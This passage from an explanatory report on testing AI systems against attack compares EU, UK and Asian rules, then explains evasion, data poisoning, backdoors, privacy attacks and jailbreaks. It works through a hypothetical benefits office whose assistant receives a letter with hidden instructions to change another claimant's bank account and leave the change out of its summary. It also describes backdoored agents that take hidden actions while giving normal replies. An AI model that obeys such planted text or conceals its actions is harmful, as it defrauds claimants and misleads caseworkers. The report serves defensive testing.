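It is debatable whether the office's assistant is high-risk. A caseworker still decides each claim, and the Act exempts a system that performs only a narrow procedural task or does preparatory work for a human assessment, unless it profiles people. The office might argue that writing summaries is preparatory and that updating a bank account is procedural. The danger from an attacker depends largely on what the AI has permission to do, but the exemption depends on how much it influences decisions about people. The assistant's permission to update bank accounts, which makes it most worth attacking,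 may therefore have little bearing on whether Article 15 applies.

The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. Prabhakar and colleagues record that Regulation 2026/1744, part of the reform known as the Digital Omnibus, changed the dates for several of them. The rules for listed uses such as benefits decisions now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. For most listed uses, providers check their own compliance. They must keep the test reports in a technical file that authorities can demand, but need not publish them.

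### The EU AI Act: adversarial testing of the largest models

Article 55, by contrast, explicitly requires adversarial testing. The duty has applied since August 2025, but the Commission has been able to enforce it only since 2 August 2026. The Commission can request information about a model, obtain access to evaluate it, require the provider to reduce risks, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. It can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets out these powers.

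The Act contains almost nothing about how to test. A voluntary Code of Practice fills part of the gap. Providers that follow it use qualified, independent external evaluators as well as their own staff, and send any available external reports to the Commission's AI Office with their own report on the model. Article 55 gives customers such as the benefits office no right to see these reports.

Testers who try to persuade a model to break its rules measure only the model's resistance, so the office would still have to test its own system.

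### The EU's July 2026 Action Plan

The Action Plan of 7 July 2026 is a policy communication and creates no legal duties for companies. It promises a good deal of testing, but almost none of it is meant to find out whether a deployed AI system can withstand an attacker.

Its largest testing project is an EU capacity for evaluating AI models, planned for 2027. The European Commission considers it urgent because most of the leading organisations that evaluate models before release are based outside the EU. The new evaluators would assess what models can do, in cybersecurity and other fields, and whether the developers' safeguards work. Assessing what models can do is capability evaluation, while checking the safeguards overlaps with resistance testing in the same way as tests under Article 55. The evaluators would help providers comply with the AI Act but would have no power to certify compliance.

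A separate testing platform is due by the end of 2026. The EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA and the Commission's Joint Research Centre will run it for organisations that want to know how well AI performs defensive work such as finding flaws and responding to incidents. Participants supply their own model access and tools, pay their own costs and remain responsible for their methods. ENISA will combine the results. This arrangement saves public money, but results from different methods will be hard to compare.

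The platform will also let operators try out AI in simulated copies of critical infrastructure. These copies would be well suited to testing whether an attacker can fool the defensive AI itself, for example by planting instructions in a log file it reads, but the plan does not list this among the platform's purposes. In a footnote, the Commission explains that testing whether AI suits a security task requires different skills and resources from evaluating a model's risks under the AI Act. Neither activity tests how well a deployed system resists attack.

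The plan does address that problem in one sentence, under which organisations must carefully assess and mitigate poisoning, adversarial attacks and prompt injection "in line with relevant provisions of the AI Act". For high-risk systems this mainly means Article 15, which the Omnibus had just delayed until December 2027. Until then, the plan lists prompt injection as a risk the benefits office must assess, but the provision that would compel it to do so is not in force.

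Older EU cybersecurity laws, which the plan treats as the foundation for preparedness, partly fill the gap. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) comes closer to resistance testing than the plan itself. It requires financial firms selected by their supervisors to undergo "threat-led" penetration tests, normally at least every three years, in which testers imitate real attackers on live systems that support critical functions. DORA does not single out AI, but the tests can cover a bank's AI assistant if it supports such a function. The NIS2 Directive covers public administration as well as sectors such as energy and health. It requires organisations to assess whether their security measures work, but does not prescribe tests as demanding as DORA's. A benefits office in the EU could therefore handle as much money as a bank but have a much weaker duty to test its systems against attack.

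### The British measures of October 2026

The British government announced its measures on 12 October 2026, and most of them are intentions. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), ministers will explore stronger protections through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, look at how organisations could report near misses, and work out how to respond to serious incidents involving AI agents. The announcement sets no date for these steps and does not require anyone to test an AI system.

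The AI Security Institute, a government body, was already evaluating the newest models after working with developers and the US government. The announcement does not specify whether the institute was measuring the models' abilities, their resistance to attack or both. Separately, two pilots had used AI to help find and fix more than a thousand potential vulnerabilities in government systems, rather than testing the AI itself.

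The Bill, as the government introduced it in November 2025, would extend existing security rules to data centres, companies that manage computer systems for others, and critical suppliers, and would speed up incident reporting. A benefits office is not on that list, although the company that runs its servers may be. The additions under consideration are the reporting of AI incidents and near misses, and protection against "loss of control", in which an autonomous system evades human oversight. Neither addition would require anyone to test a system by attacking it. Reports of near misses could still improve later tests by giving testers real attacks to copy, if offices notice those attacks.

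The Cabinet Office also promises support for AI verification, a young field that checks claims about how developers built and tested their systems. This could eventually matter to buyers, who now have to take most such claims on trust, but the details will follow only "in the coming months". The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told developers, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system." He added that the government would legislate wherever necessary, but the package does not yet require developers to follow his advice.

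### Australia and Norway

Australia's guidance applies more directly to offices that use AI. The Digital Transformation Agency's 2025 AI technical standard is for government agencies that build or buy AI systems, and its criterion 104 covers adversarial testing. The criterion uses the word "should", so the testing is recommended but not required. Agencies are the right audience for this recommendation because they can test their own assistants with their own documents and permissions, which a model's developer cannot do.

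Norway's Digital Security Act, in force since October 2025, requires providers of important services to take security measures in proportion to the risk and to report serious incidents. These requirements cover AI systems that such services depend on, but the Act does not create a separate test for AI systems.

### Asian states

China has some of the most concrete requirements in Asia. Under interim measures from 2023, companies must undergo a security assessment before they offer the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. For part of that assessment, technical requirements from 2024 call for a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those it is asked. This gives the authorities a fixed threshold for comparing providers, which hardly any other government has. But many of the questions concern content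 that the state forbids, and a fixed set of questions does not test resistance to attackers who adapt their methods, so a model could meet the threshold and still obey an instruction planted in a letter.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, a comprehensive AI law, has been in force since January 2026. It requires developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life and submit the results to the science ministry. The Act does not specify a method, though adversarial testing would be an obvious choice.

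According to Prabhakar and colleagues, Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 relies on guidance, requests for information and public disclosure, with no penalties for companies. Japan's AI Safety Institute has also published a detailed guide to red teaming. Japan could therefore do well on the five-step scale even though Japanese companies are free to ignore the guide. Singapore also relies on non-binding tools, including a framework for AI agents issued in January 2026. India has a data protection law, but its AI governance guidelines of November 2025 are voluntary.

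### Comparing the requirements

A wider survey finds a similar pattern. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assesses how ready 24 countries are for risks from advanced AI, using public information up to 31 August 2026. The report, by writers from Renmin University and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, finds most of the countries relatively well prepared in their institutions but weaker in technical evaluation and in checking compliance. Fewer than 30% (at most seven countries) have relatively stable arrangements for an indicator that includes limits on what AI systems may do.

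The survey leaves out military AI, so it cannot adequately cover a measure such as NSPM-11. It also defines red teaming as a search for vulnerabilities, limitations and opportunities for misuse, which again combines resistance with capability. The World Internet Conference recommends red teaming before deployment wherever harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. Few of the duties in the table below require as much for a system used by a public office.

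| Instrument | Who tests | What they test | Does it bind? | By when | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: NSPM-11 | National security agencies | All AI they adopt; the text implies resistance but does not spell it out | Yes, for agencies; exercises with companies are optional | Methods due for White House review by 3 October 2026 | No provision for publishing results |
| US: M-25-21 | Civilian agencies | High-impact AI in expected use; mainly reliability | Yes, for agencies | April 2026 | The agency |
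| US: Executive Order 14409 | Government, with willing developers | Models' hacking ability (capability evaluation) | No | Framework ready since August 2026 | Government; participating companies know the details |
| EU: AI Act, Articles 9 and 15 | Providers of high-risk systems | Resistance to attack, by methods the provider chooses | Yes | 2 December 2027 for listed uses; 2 August 2028 for AI in products | The provider; authorities on demand |
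| EU: AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the largest general-purpose models | The model's systemic risks, including whether its safeguards hold | Yes | Since August 2025; enforceable since 2 August 2026 | The AI Office |
| EU: DORA | Financial firms that supervisors select | Live systems behind critical functions, with or without AI | Yes | Normally at least every three years | The firm and its supervisors |
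| EU: Action Plan, evaluation capacity | New European evaluators | Models' capabilities and safeguards | No | 2027 | Providers and the AI Office |
| EU: Action Plan, testing platform | Organisations that volunteer | How well AI performs defensive security work | No | End of 2026 | Participants; ENISA combines the outcomes |
| UK: October 2026 measures | AI Security Institute | The newest models; the announcement gives no detail | No | Under way | Not stated |
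| Australia: AI technical standard | Government agencies | AI systems they build or buy, including by adversarial testing | No ("should") | No general deadline | The agency |
| China: generative AI rules | Providers of public services | Mainly whether the model refuses forbidden requests | Yes | Before launch | The internet regulator |
| South Korea: AI Basic Act | Developers of very large models | Risks over the model's life, by methods the developer chooses | Yes | Since January 2026 | The science ministry |
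| Japan and Singapore: guidance | Companies that choose to | Whatever the company selects | No | No deadline | The company |

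## Which attacks do testers try?

Under most of these rules, testers choose the attacks themselves, so they need a catalogue of what an adversary might do. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published one in March 2025 as AI 100-2e2025. In it, Vassilev and colleagues treat predictive AI, which assigns labels or estimates numbers, separately from generative AI. The benefits office could well have both kinds, with a language model behind its assistant and a smaller predictive model that flags forged payslips.

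### Goal, knowledge, access and stage

The taxonomy lists three goals that attackers may have against any kind of AI. An attack on availability keeps other people from using the system, for example through a letter that gives the assistant an endless task. An attack on integrity gets the system to produce what the attacker wants, such as a false entry in a case file. An attack on privacy extracts information about people in the data or about the model itself. For generative AI, the taxonomy adds a fourth goal, misuse, in which someone gets around the owner's restrictions on the model's output.

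Attackers differ in how much they know about the system. A white-box attacker knows everything, including the training data and the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and look at the answers. A grey-box attacker falls in between and may know the model's design but not its weights.

Fatima considers black-box attacks more relevant because outsiders rarely get full access to a commercial model. That is true of models that stay on their supplier's servers, but anyone can download the weights of an open model, and attacks that work on one model often work on others. White-box tests also give an idea of the worst case, which is useful even if an attacker is unlikely to have full access.

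An attacker's access determines which attacks are possible and largely determines when they can happen. Someone who can slip examples into the training data can attack before the model is finished, but someone who can only mail letters has to wait until the office is using it.

| Attack | Usual goal | What the attacker must control | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Integrity | An input to the running model | Deployment |
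| Data poisoning | Availability or integrity | Part of the training data | Training |
| Backdoor | Integrity, privacy or misuse | The training data or the model, and later an input with the trigger | Training, then deployment |
| Membership inference, data extraction | Privacy | Questions to the model | Deployment |
| Model extraction | Privacy | Questions to the model | Deployment |
| Jailbreak | Misuse | Questions to the model | Deployment |
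| Indirect prompt injection | Availability, integrity or privacy | A document that the system will read | Deployment |

### Evasion

Suppose the payslip model represents a scan as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for the brightness of each pixel, and turns them into a score. A forger wants the payslip to look the same to a person but to get a better score. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat this as an optimisation problem. Let x be the input, y its correct label, and L the model's loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets further from the correct one. The attacker looks for the change d that solves:

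maximise L(x + d, y), where no element of d is larger than e in either direction

The limit e stands for how much the attacker can alter an input before a person would notice. The developer, in contrast, tries to choose weights that minimize this worst-case loss on average. Developers usually attempt this through adversarial training, in which they repeatedly attack the model during training and teach it the correct answers to the altered inputs.

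A model that only multiplies and adds shows why a small e can be enough. Suppose it multiplies each of 1,000 inputs by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. The forger can change each input by at most 0.05, so changing one input moves the score by at most 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, which hardly matters. But if the forger raises every input that has a positive weight and lowers every input that has a negative one, each by 0.05, the 1,000 changes together raise the score by 0.5. If the model flags payslips that score below zero, a forgery that used to score −0.3 now scores 0.2 and passes.

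Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, give the general rule that the shift in the model's output equals e, the limit on the change to each input, times the average size of the weights times the number of inputs. With e fixed, the shift grows with the number of inputs, and a scanned page can have millions of pixels.

Random specks on a scan don't have this effect, because they raise the score about as often as they lower it. If the signs of the 1,000 changes were random, the score would typically shift by only about 0.016, about a thirtieth of the forger's shift.

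Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a linear model that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. It got 1.6% of ordinary images wrong but 99% of the altered ones, even though people could still read the digits. A more complex network misclassified 89.4% of altered images. Training it with random noise left the error rate between 86% and 90%, while training it on images altered by the attack lowered the rate to 17.9%.

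That 17.9% applies only to an attack that takes a single step in the direction that raises the loss fastest. Mądry and colleagues used a stronger attack, which takes many small steps and restarts from many random points. Even after adversarial training, their model for small colour photographs labelled only 46% of them correctly under the strongest attack. Failing to find a harmful change also doesn't prove that none exists, which would take a mathematical guarantee.

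These calculations need the model's weights. A black-box tester, who lacks them, can send many slightly different inputs and watch how the answers change. According to Vassilev and colleagues, this typically takes recent methods fewer than 1,000 queries. The tester can also train a substitute model, attack it, and try the successful inputs on the real model.

Real fraudsters often use much simpler methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a New Jersey man who, according to prosecutors, wore wigs to get fake driving licences past a face recognition service as part of a $2.5 million unemployment benefit fraud. Researchers also found 100 evasion attempts among 4,600 web page samples that a commercial phishing detector had been unsure about. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, and none seemed to have solved an optimisation problem. A test limited to mathematically optimal attacks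 could therefore miss the ones an office is most likely to face.

The formula is harder to use on text, because testers cannot change a word by a small amount such as 0.05. Instead, they replace words, alter spellings or rephrase sentences, and they have to check that the meaning stays the same.

### Poisoning and backdoors

Poisoning changes what a model learns. Crude poisoning makes the model worse at everything, so ordinary accuracy tests usually reveal it. Targeted poisoning affects only a few chosen cases, such as one person's claim. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until an input contains the attacker's trigger.

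Poisoned data can enter a training set wherever a developer collects material that others can edit. Some training sets are lists of web addresses, for example, and an attacker can buy a lapsed address and put new content there. The benefits office would also risk taking in poisoned data if it trained its assistant further on old letters, since the fraud ring could have written some of them.

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, report a 2025 case in which a security researcher using the pseudonym Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese language model, learned from it, and users could then get past the model's safeguards.

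An attacker may need little data to poison a model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training text, each containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. With 250 documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally without it, but with 100 the attack failed. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

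The experiments by Souly and colleagues count heavily against the common assumption that an attacker needs to control a fixed share of the training data, which would protect large models. Fatima's primer, for instance, suggests that models trained on large and diverse datasets may be less prone to poisoning. The experiments do not show that 250 documents would be enough for the much larger models now in use, or for a subtler backdoor than one that produces gibberish. In a separate experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

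Attackers design backdoors so that tests of normal behaviour miss them. In Souly and colleagues' threat model, the poisoned model must keep its usual behaviour and abilities when the trigger is absent. Testers can hardly guess the trigger either. If it is ten random lowercase letters, there are about 141 trillion possibilities.

The trigger can also be something ordinary. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) gives the example of a model that behaves harmfully when its instructions mention a particular year. Such a model could pass every test in December and become harmful in January if the testers never changed the year in its instructions.

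The harm from an attack may not appear in the model's answer. *SilentCall* (2026) describes backdoored agents that make a different tool call when the trigger is present but give the user the same reply. Testers at the benefits office would therefore have to check what the assistant does to the case files as well as read its summaries.

### What tests can and cannot find in a tampered model

Banerjee and Aarne distinguish sabotage, which makes a model less capable, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. Sabotage is fairly easy to find because scores on standard benchmarks drop. They also consider systematic political bias easy to detect, since testers can keep asking about sensitive subjects, although people will disagree about what counts as neutral. They worry most about secret loyalties, in which a model schemes for the attacker without needing a trigger, but they think current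 models lack the abilities for this.

Testers judge black-box tests inadequate for finding backdoors. White-box tests, which examine the model's weights and internal activity, can often find backdoors that black-box tests miss, but they are expensive for very large models. An attacker who knows the detection method can also design a backdoor to avoid it.

Recent results support both parts of that judgement. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports on a Microsoft scanner that tries to reconstruct unknown triggers. It identified 36 of 41 poisoned models whose backdoors produced a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. But 13 is a small sample, and a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would still raise no false alarms on 13 about a quarter of the time. The largest model tested had 14 billion weights, and the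 paper concludes that the scanner cannot certify a large frontier model.

The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) produced phrases about deployment when applied to a model whose trigger was a marker containing the word "deployment". None of the phrases set off the backdoor, but they would have narrowed an investigator's search for the trigger. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), on a US government research programme, still describes backdoors as difficult to detect and remove, and recommends several overlapping defences.

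Filtering the training data is another option, but the filter would have to be extremely accurate. Banerjee and Aarne calculate that an attacker facing a filter that catches 99.9% of poisoned text would need about 287 million poisoned tokens (words or pieces of words) to get enough through. That is 0.00029% of the training text of a very large model.

This makes the attack sound easier than it is, because the attacker would have to plant about 250,000 documents instead of 250. But the calculation also assumes that the filter misses documents at random. An attacker who works out what kind of document it misses could need only 250. Banerjee and Aarne also cite an experiment in which a language model acting as a filter failed to pick out the poisoned examples even after the researchers told it exactly how the attack worked.

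They admit that they don't know how to test resistance to poisoning in pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Later training may remove the planted behaviour, so a tester would have to follow the model through its whole development to see whether the attack worked. If it worked and the behaviour was hard to remove, the developer might have to start again at enormous cost. They suggest using copies of the training system, but aren't sure this would be realistic enough. They are more confident about government exercises that attack the developers' infrastructure.

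A dishonest supplier is harder to guard against than an outsider who plants documents. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that a malicious trainer can give a model a backdoor that only the holder of a secret key can use. For some models, the trainer can follow the prescribed training procedure and still create the backdoor by manipulating the procedure's random numbers.

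Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) prove in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that a trainer can plant backdoors in a large class of networks, and that no inspection can reliably detect these backdoors, even with access to all the weights. This rules out a general test that would clear any model of backdoors, whatever its supplier did. The theorems concern particular constructions, however, and don't show that anyone has planted such a backdoor in a commercial language model.

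The results don't carry over directly to poisoned data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) notes that the cryptographic constructions require the attacker to alter the model or its training randomness, which someone who only plants documents cannot do. It treats reconstructing a trigger in a poisoned model as a learning problem. So there is more reason to hope for a good test against poisoned documents than against a malicious supplier.

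It is easy to check whether someone has swapped the approved model for a poisoned one, because the model's hash, a short fingerprint computed from its weights, will change. Banerjee and Aarne recommend comparing hashes regularly while the model is in use. If the hashes match, the benefits office knows it is running the model the supplier approved, but that model could have been poisoned before approval.

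### Privacy attacks and model theft

Membership inference is an attempt to find out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. Finding this out can itself be harmful, for example if everyone in the data has the same rare disease. The attack works because models tend to have a lower loss on records they were trained on. In the simplest version, the attacker guesses "member" whenever the loss falls below a threshold. A version that needs more computation trains many similar models, some with the record and some without it, to learn how the two groups differ.

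Testers should measure how many members the attack finds while wrongly flagging very few other people, because overall accuracy can mislead. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 people were in the data. An attack that flags 90% of the members and 10% of everyone else is right about 90 people and wrong about 990. One that flags only 10% of the members and 0.1% of everyone else is right about ten people and wrong about roughly ten. The second attack misses most members, but the people it flags are far more likely to be members.

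Data extraction recovers the training text itself. Testers measure it by planting canaries, which are invented records that could not occur by chance. The office might add a fictitious claimant with a random nine-digit number to the letters it uses for training. After training, testers compare the probability the model assigns to that number with those it assigns to other nine-digit numbers, a measure called exposure. If the canary ranks first among a billion possibilities, the model has memorised it.

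Testers can also give the model the beginning of a real record and count how often it completes the rest correctly. According to Vassilev and colleagues, attackers who know more can extract more. The violent former partner, who already knows the claimant's name and date of birth, can therefore extract more than a stranger could.

Differential privacy, a training method that limits how much any one record can affect the model, reduces both risks but usually makes the model somewhat less accurate. It does not protect the case files that the assistant opens while working. An attacker can extract these by asking the right question or planting an instruction, even if the model never trained on them.

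In model extraction, the attacker trains a copy of a model on that model's answers. The attacker generally can't make an exact copy, but one that performs about as well may be enough. Testers measure how often the copy agrees with the original on new inputs and how many queries the attacker used to train it.

The fraud ring would want a copy of the payslip model so that it could test forgeries in private. But to make the copy, it would have to send a letter for every query, and the reply might reveal only whether the claim went ahead. A public website that gave an instant verdict on uploaded payslips would make the model much easier to steal. Limits on the number of queries help, although Vassilev and colleagues warn that a determined attacker with enough resources can get around them.

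### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and agent hijacking

Attackers who can prompt a language model directly may try to jailbreak it. Vassilev and colleagues describe two weaknesses behind many jailbreaks. First, developers train a model both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and a role-play or a demand for a certain style of answer can make these aims conflict. Second, safety training covers fewer kinds of text than general training, so the model may correctly interpret a harmful request in a rare language or a simple code but fail to refuse it.

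Testers can automate the search for successful attacks by having one model write the attempts and another judge whether the target's answers break the rules. The attacking model then revises its wording, sometimes over a long conversation that starts harmlessly. The judging model can be wrong, so people need to check a sample of its verdicts.

A direct prompt injection also comes from the user, but it overrides the operator's instructions and needn't involve anything the model's developer forbids. Suppose the office has told its assistant to show caseworkers only their own cases. The dishonest employee might persuade it to open someone else's. Summarising a case file is a normal task for the model, so its safety training is unlikely to prevent this. If the office's instruction is the only protection, anyone who can persuade the assistant to ignore it can read the file.

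Employees may also coax the assistant into revealing its instructions, which would help them plan the next attempt. Testers can measure how much it reveals by comparing its answers with the real instructions.

In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions in a letter, web page or email that the model reads, instead of giving them to the model directly. The victim is often the person using the system. According to Vassilev and colleagues, attackers can hide the instructions from people, encode them, or have the model fetch the rest from somewhere else. An injected email could instruct an assistant to send copies of the email to everyone in the address book.

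The office's guidance documents are an especially good place to plant instructions, because a guidance document can affect the assistant every time it looks up that subject, while a letter affects it only once. Planting instructions this way is often called poisoning, but it doesn't change the model, and removing the document ends the attack.

In agent hijacking, an injection takes control of a system that can act. An agent works in a loop in which the model chooses a tool, the software runs it, and the result goes into the model's next input. Each result can bring in planted text. As with a backdoored agent, testers have to check the case files themselves, because the assistant may also describe an action it never carried out.

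The NIST taxonomy covers agents in only two paragraphs and describes security research on them as early-stage. NIST plans to update the taxonomy every year, and its coverage of agents needs updating most.

### From a planted letter to an altered case file

An injection gets the assistant to do something that no letter should be able to cause. For example, a member of the fraud ring who has a small claim of his own might write to report a new address and add instructions in tiny, pale print at the bottom, telling the assistant to open another claimant's file and replace the bank account in it. A forged letter that asks the office, in a claimant's name, to pay into a new account is ordinary fraud, and might fool a busy clerk as well as the assistant.

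The office scans the letter, and software converts it to text, including print that a person would overlook. The office could discard text that is too faint or small for a person to read, and run a filter that looks for instructions. These measures would stop careless attackers, but the ring could write the instructions in normal print and word them like an ordinary request. The EchoLeak email got past Microsoft's filter in much the same way.

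Next, the office's software adds the letter's text to the model's input, after the office's instructions. The software can mark where the letter begins and ends and tell the model to treat everything in between only as information. This helps, as does training a model to put its operator's instructions first, but neither guarantees that the model will ignore instructions in the letter.

A stronger safeguard is to divide the work between two models. The first has no tools. It reads the letter and fills in a form with fixed fields for the sender's reference number, the type of change and the new details. The second can update files but sees only the form. The planted instruction doesn't reach the second model unless a field has room for it, so a box for "other remarks" could defeat the safeguard. The form can also carry false details, because the design doesn't check whether the letter is true.

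If the instruction gets through, the assistant tries to open the other claimant's file. Ordinary software can stop it with rules that don't depend on the model. When the letter arrives, the case-management system could give the assistant access only to the file that matches the sender's reference number. It could also hold every change of bank account until the claimant confirms it by telephone.

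Such rules can still fail if the office sets them up badly. The ring might send a letter changing the telephone number on the victim's file, then wait for the office to call the new number about the new bank account. The office should therefore call a number that has been on file for some time, and treat a recent change of number as a reason for extra checks.

If all of this fails, the case file contains the ring's account number, and the next payment will go there. A caseworker who reads only the assistant's summary may not notice, because the planted text can also include an instruction to leave the change out. The office may still prevent the loss if its software, rather than the assistant, sends a notice of every change to the victim's old address and waits a few days before paying into a new account. A log that links each change to the letter that caused it would then let the office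 find that letter and look for others like it.

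## How is a deployed system tested, step by step?

The benefits office needs someone to send letters like the fraud ring's and then check the case files to see whether its safeguards stopped them. Sending the letters is a fairly small part of the work. Testers first have to get permission, learn how the system fits together and set up somewhere safe to attack it. Afterwards, the office has to fix the weaknesses they find and check that the fixes work. Most of these steps come from ordinary security testing, but testers have to adapt them because a language model may respond differently to the same letter each time.

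### Permission and rules

Breaking into a computer system without permission is a crime in most countries, so the office starts with a written authorisation. The office can authorise testing only on systems it controls. If the model runs on the supplier's servers and another company hosts the case files, the testers need permission from both companies. A supplier that doesn't know about the test may also suspend the office's account when it sees hundreds of malicious prompts, and the real assistant would stop working.

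The rules of engagement set out what the testers may attack and when, what they must do if they find real personal data, and whom to call if something breaks. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) calls for making such rules standard for AI, along with common templates for reporting flaws and a "safe harbor" that protects testers who act in good faith. This protection matters most to outsiders who find a flaw without having a contract.

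The office should also decide in advance what counts as a successful attack, because if it waits for the results, it will be tempted to explain away the unfavourable ones. Majumdar and colleagues advise organisations to define what they cannot allow a system to do, as well as what they want from it. For example, the office might decide that a letter must never change another person's file, and that nobody may receive a claimant's address without an identity check.

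### A map of the system and a choice of attacks

Next, the testers map everything the assistant reads or can change, and who runs each component. They should check the actual settings, because these often differ from the policy. For example, the office may believe that the assistant can open only the sender's file when its account can open all of them. Testers can find this kind of fault before writing any malicious letters.

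The map also includes three people, because an attack may have to get past all of them. One confirms bank account changes by telephone, another reads the summaries, and the third would get the complaint if a payment went missing.

The testers then choose threat models. Three weeks isn't long enough to test against every attacker the office might face, so they might select the fraud ring, the violent former partner and the dishonest employee, and leave the foreign intelligence service to a separate test of the supplier and the servers. For the fraud ring, they try planted instructions and forged payslips, along with some simple forgeries like those real fraudsters often use.

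The attacks must also suit the system's job. In *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026), Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari give the example of a bank's chatbot, which can get a misleading score if it is tested with prompts unrelated to banking. They suggest scoring relevant and irrelevant prompts separately. Testers may have some interest in whether the benefits assistant will explain how to make a bomb, but the result reveals little about whether a letter can redirect a payment.

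The language of the test letters matters for the same reason. Developers have mostly tuned their filters on English, and Srivastava and colleagues warn that attacks in other languages, or in a mixture of languages, can get past them. If the office receives letters in Polish and Arabic, its testers should write some test letters in those languages.

### A copy or the live service

Testers can let every attack run to the end on a copy of the system filled with invented claimants, then restore the files and try again hundreds of times. If they tested the live service, a successful attack could send a real person's rent money to the wrong account, and the testers would also see claimants' actual illnesses and incomes.

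But a copy never exactly matches the live system. Its permissions may be freshly configured, while an administrator may have widened the live assistant's permissions two years ago to solve an urgent problem and forgotten to change them back. The copy also won't have the same old files, or staff hurrying through a backlog. Majumdar and colleagues point out that people use a system in ways its developers did not expect, and that some failures appear only under the load of real use.

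The sensible compromise is to run most attacks on a copy of the system and a few harmless ones in the live service. In the live service, the office can create a file for an invented claimant and send a letter that tells the assistant to add a meaningless word to it. If the word appears, the office has shown that a letter can make the assistant change a file, without anyone losing money. A manager has to know about the test, but the caseworkers shouldn't, because the test is partly meant to show whether anyone notices.

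The copy needs to be isolated from the internet and the real case files, or a test attack on it could become a real attack.

### How much to tell the testers

In a black-box test, the testers know only what an outsider would. The results often understate what an attacker could do, even though this kind of test sounds the most realistic. The fraud ring can spend a year learning how the office reacts to letters, while the testers have three weeks and may need two of them to work out what the ring already knows.

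Testers have little time, but they find more flaws per day and can often tell why an attack worked if the office shows them the assistant's instructions, its permissions, the filter settings and the logs. Few suppliers will hand over a model's weights, so many offices can arrange at most a grey-box test.

The drawback is that some attacks the testers find may depend on information no outsider could get. To deal with this, they can work as outsiders for the first few days before opening the documents, and record what an attacker would have needed to know for each successful attack.

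### Six ways to look for attacks

According to Microsoft's *AI Testing and Evaluation*, there is no single agreed way to categorise AI tests. The office can usefully compare methods by who or what comes up with the attacks.

| Method | Main strength | Main cost | Blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed test set | Repeats the same attacks, so versions are easy to compare | Cheap to run, but someone has to keep it up to date | Attackers who adapt; models whose developers trained them on the set |
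| Automated search | Tries thousands of variations | Computing time and many queries | Goals that software cannot score |
| Models that attack models | Can adapt over a whole conversation | Computing time, and people to check the grading | Attacks the model refuses to write or cannot think of |
| Expert team | Combines flaws in the model, the software and the office's procedures | Weeks of skilled work | Few repetitions; whatever the team knows little about |
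| Public competition or bug bounty | Draws on many people's ideas | Prizes, and staff to sort the reports | Anything the public may not touch |
| Monitoring after release | Covers real attackers and real work | Staff to investigate alerts | Attacks that look like ordinary work |

A fixed set is the easiest to start with, and researchers have published many. Among those that Srivastava and colleagues describe, JailBench has 540 harmful requests in Chinese, which software expanded into 10,800 jailbreak prompts. CySecBench has 12,662 prompts that ask for help with hacking. SafetyBench has 11,435 multiple-choice questions that test whether a model can identify what is unsafe, not whether it can resist an attacker. None of these was written for an assistant that handles benefit letters, so the office would have to write most of its own set.

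Good results on a fixed set of attacks can be very misleading. Srivastava and colleagues cite research on a broad range of recent defences with reported attack success rates near zero on fixed sets. When the researchers designed attacks around each defence, more than 90% got through. These attackers had more skill and knowledge than most fraudsters, but the gap between the two rates is so large that a low rate on a fixed set is weak evidence of resistance.

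Automated search changes the wording, spelling or encoding of an attack and keeps the changes that make it more effective. In one experiment cited in the review, tricks such as invisible characters and look-alike letters got past some widely used filters up to 100% of the time. They matter more for email attachments than for paper mail, because a scanner can't detect an invisible character on a printed page.

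A search also needs a measure of progress. Checking only whether the bank account changed gives a yes-or-no result, which provides little guidance until an attack has succeeded. The testers can instead give partial credit when the assistant mentions the planted instruction, more when it tries to open the other claimant's file, and more again when it succeeds.

Expert teams are expensive and slow, but they are the most likely to find an attack that involves several parts of the office. A person might think of sending one letter to change the telephone number on a file and then another to change the bank account. Software that varies the wording of one letter would not find this attack unless someone had already thought of sending two.

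Srivastava and colleagues recommend relying mainly on automated tools and saving experts for the most complex or novel attacks. That is reasonable for a developer that releases a new version every few weeks. An office testing its assistant for the first time should probably rely mainly on experts, because it doesn't yet know which attacks are worth automating.

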